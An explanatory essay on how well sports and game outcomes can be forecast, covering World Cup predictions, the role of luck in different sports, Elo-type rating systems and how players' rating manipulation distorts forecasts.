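*Here's who'll win the World Cup, according to science* (Noone, 2026) describes a university team's forecast for the 2026 men's World Cup, which also combined several sources. The team used eight years of international results, bookmakers' odds, player ratings and market values, and simulated the tournament 100,000 times. Spain was the most likely champion, followed by England.

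It is hard to judge a World Cup forecast by whether its favourite wins. Even a strong favourite in a field of 48 might have a 15% chance, so a perfect forecaster would usually name the wrong champion. BioBioChile's *Matemático que acertó últimos 3 campeones perdió su racha en Mundial 2026* (2026) reports that Joachim Klement named three champions in a row, then picked the Netherlands, whom Morocco knocked out in the round of 32. If each of his picks had a 15% chance, the chance of getting three in a row was about 1 in 300. With hundreds of people publishing predictions, somebody will probably do it by luck, and newspapers write about that person. Euronews' *World Cup 2026* (2026) introduced its analysts as having "called it twice", which about one forecaster in 44 would do if each pick had a 15% chance.

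Scoring every match is much better, but the 104 matches of a World Cup are still few. Shelopugin and Sirotkin scored predictions for 592 matches from the World Cups and continental championships played since 2021, including the 2026 World Cup. Their model beat Elo by a large margin, 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.053. With the same match-to-match variation, a single World Cup would give an interval 2.4 times as wide, which would just include zero. Over all national-team matches, the two systems differed by 0.011. Detecting a difference that small from World Cup matches alone would take about 1,500 matches, or 14 tournaments.

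The best forecasting method also changed from one season to the next in club competitions. In Csurilla and Csató's test, a model that used Elo and squad values in one equation gave the best forecast of the 2023–24 season, and squad values alone gave the best forecast of 2024–25. The simple average of the two forecasts was best over both seasons together, though not in either season alone.

### Why luck limits accuracy

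Even a forecaster who knew each side's true strength would often pick the loser, and more often in some sports than in others. *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020) reports how often bookmakers pick the winner in five sports, from 74% of the time in basketball to 54% in football.

Thurstone's model explains what sets the limit. Write u for the standard deviation of true strength among the teams and σ for that of one team's performance on the day. If opponents meet at random, the stronger side wins a share of games equal to

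$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)$$

If strength varies between teams as much as performance varies from day to day, the best possible accuracy is 75%. If strength varies half as much, it is 65%. Reversing the formula turns the bookmakers' accuracy into an estimate of this ratio:

| Sport | Bookmakers' correct picks | Implied ratio of strength to luck |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 74% | 0.94 |
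| American football | 67% | 0.59 |
| Cricket | 64% | 0.47 |
| Baseball | 61% | 0.36 |

These ratios are rough. "Strength" here includes home advantage and anything else the bookmakers know. The true limits are somewhat higher, because bookmakers aren't perfect. Football doesn't fit in the table because matches can also end in a draw, which makes picking the result harder.

The number of points in a match accounts for much of the difference in how predictable sports are. Suppose the stronger side has a 55% chance of winning each point, and whoever wins more points wins the match. The stronger side then wins 57% of matches with 3 points, 63% with 11 and 84% with 101. An average football match has 2.7 goals, by Shelopugin and Sirotkin's count, while a basketball game has about a hundred scoring chances for each side. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) notes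 that because goals are so few, some forecasters prefer shots as evidence of how well a team played.

The favourite has a smaller advantage in football's extra time than in the first 90 minutes, partly because extra time is shorter. In Shelopugin and Sirotkin's model, when two teams 200 points apart play on neutral ground, the favourite has a 58% chance of winning in 90 minutes and the underdog 18%. If the match goes to extra time, the favourite has a 31% chance of winning in those 30 minutes and the underdog 13%, with a 56% chance that the period ends level. The advantage also shrinks because a draw after 90 minutes is evidence that the teams are closer than their ratings suggest.

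In card games, the deal adds luck. In *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games*, Chakraborty, Maitra and colleagues (2025) studied two-player rummy, in which each player gets 13 cards and can't see the opponent's. They changed Elo's update to compare the players' final scores instead of just recording who won, and to allow for the quality of the hands dealt.

In a simulation of games between six computer strategies that never changed, ratings took about 5,000 games to settle. (The reported total of 270,000 games is twice the 135,000 that the design produces, apparently because each game was counted once for each player.) Ordinary Elo ranked the strategies in much the same order. It put the best strategy only 41 points ahead of the third best, which means the best would win 56% of games between them.

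The paper's forecasts of rummy games reached an F1 score of 0.79, but this is weak evidence of how predictable rummy is between sensible players, because one of the six strategies played at random and another tried to lose. Using the ordinary Elo ratings, a forecaster who picked the better side in every game involving those two, and flipped a coin for the rest, would be right about 79% of the time. The adjustment for the deal is also doubtful, because the paper's own argument implies that its weight should be positive, but the best-fitting value it reports is negative.

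Elo's forecasts can still be right in games with a lot of luck, but the rating gaps are small because even the best players can't win often enough to pull far ahead. If an expert wins 55% of games against an average player, the correct gap is 35 points. With K = 20, the noise in a gap between two ratings is 59 points, so the average player would often have the higher rating. Lowering K to 2 reduces the noise to 19 points but increases the time constant to nearly 350 games. In a luck-heavy game, a low K is worth the slower adjustment if people play enough and their skill is fairly steady.

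### Players who protect or distort their ratings

A rating can decide who gets invitations, prizes and easy opponents, so people have reasons to manipulate it. The formulas can be used to calculate how much each tactic can distort forecasts, but not how often people use it.

With K = 20, a rating varies by about 42 points either side of a player's true strength. Someone who stops playing when rated 42 points too high will return with an expected score of 0.56 against an equally strong player. Under Glicko, the player's RD grows during the absence, which hardly changes the forecast but makes the rating fall faster once the player starts losing. The extra points came from opponents, who are now slightly underrated. If many people stop at their peaks, the remaining players become underrated as a group, and a newcomer who joins at the standard starting rating is overrated relative to them.

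**Second accounts.** If a player with a true strength of 2000 opens a new account at 1500, Elo forecasts a 50% chance of beating an opponent correctly rated 1500, when the true chance is 95%. If opponents always have the same rating as the account, it takes about 33 games to get within 100 points of 2000 with K = 40, and 67 with K = 20. Those opponents lose points to a player much stronger than the forecast assumed. Glicko and TrueSkill handle this much better because they treat a new account's rating as very uncertain, so it rises quickly while its opponents lose little.

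**Deliberate losses.** A player who throws ten games against equally rated opponents, with K = 20, drops 100 points. During those games the forecast is a 50% chance of winning, but the true chance is zero. Afterwards the player has a 64% chance of winning games that Elo still forecasts at 50%, which adds 0.04 to the average log loss in those games. That is about three times the largest difference between Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill on any dataset in Tang's comparison. In an online game with many such players, dealing with them would improve the forecasts more than changing the rating system.

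Professional teams sometimes have reasons not to try their hardest. A club that has already qualified may rest its best players on the last day of the group stage, and a club that won the first match of a two-match tie can lose the second narrowly and still go through. Csurilla and Csató mention that losing deliberately can benefit a team under particular conditions. They repeated their test without second matches and final group-stage rounds, which left 460 of the 600 matches. Measured by the ranked probability score, Elo's improvement on the past frequencies was 14.6% on these matches and 14.5% on all 600, which suggests that half-hearted play did little to spoil the forecasts. Shelopugin and Sirotkin tried giving less weight to national-team matches in which a side had already qualified, and their forecasts got no better.
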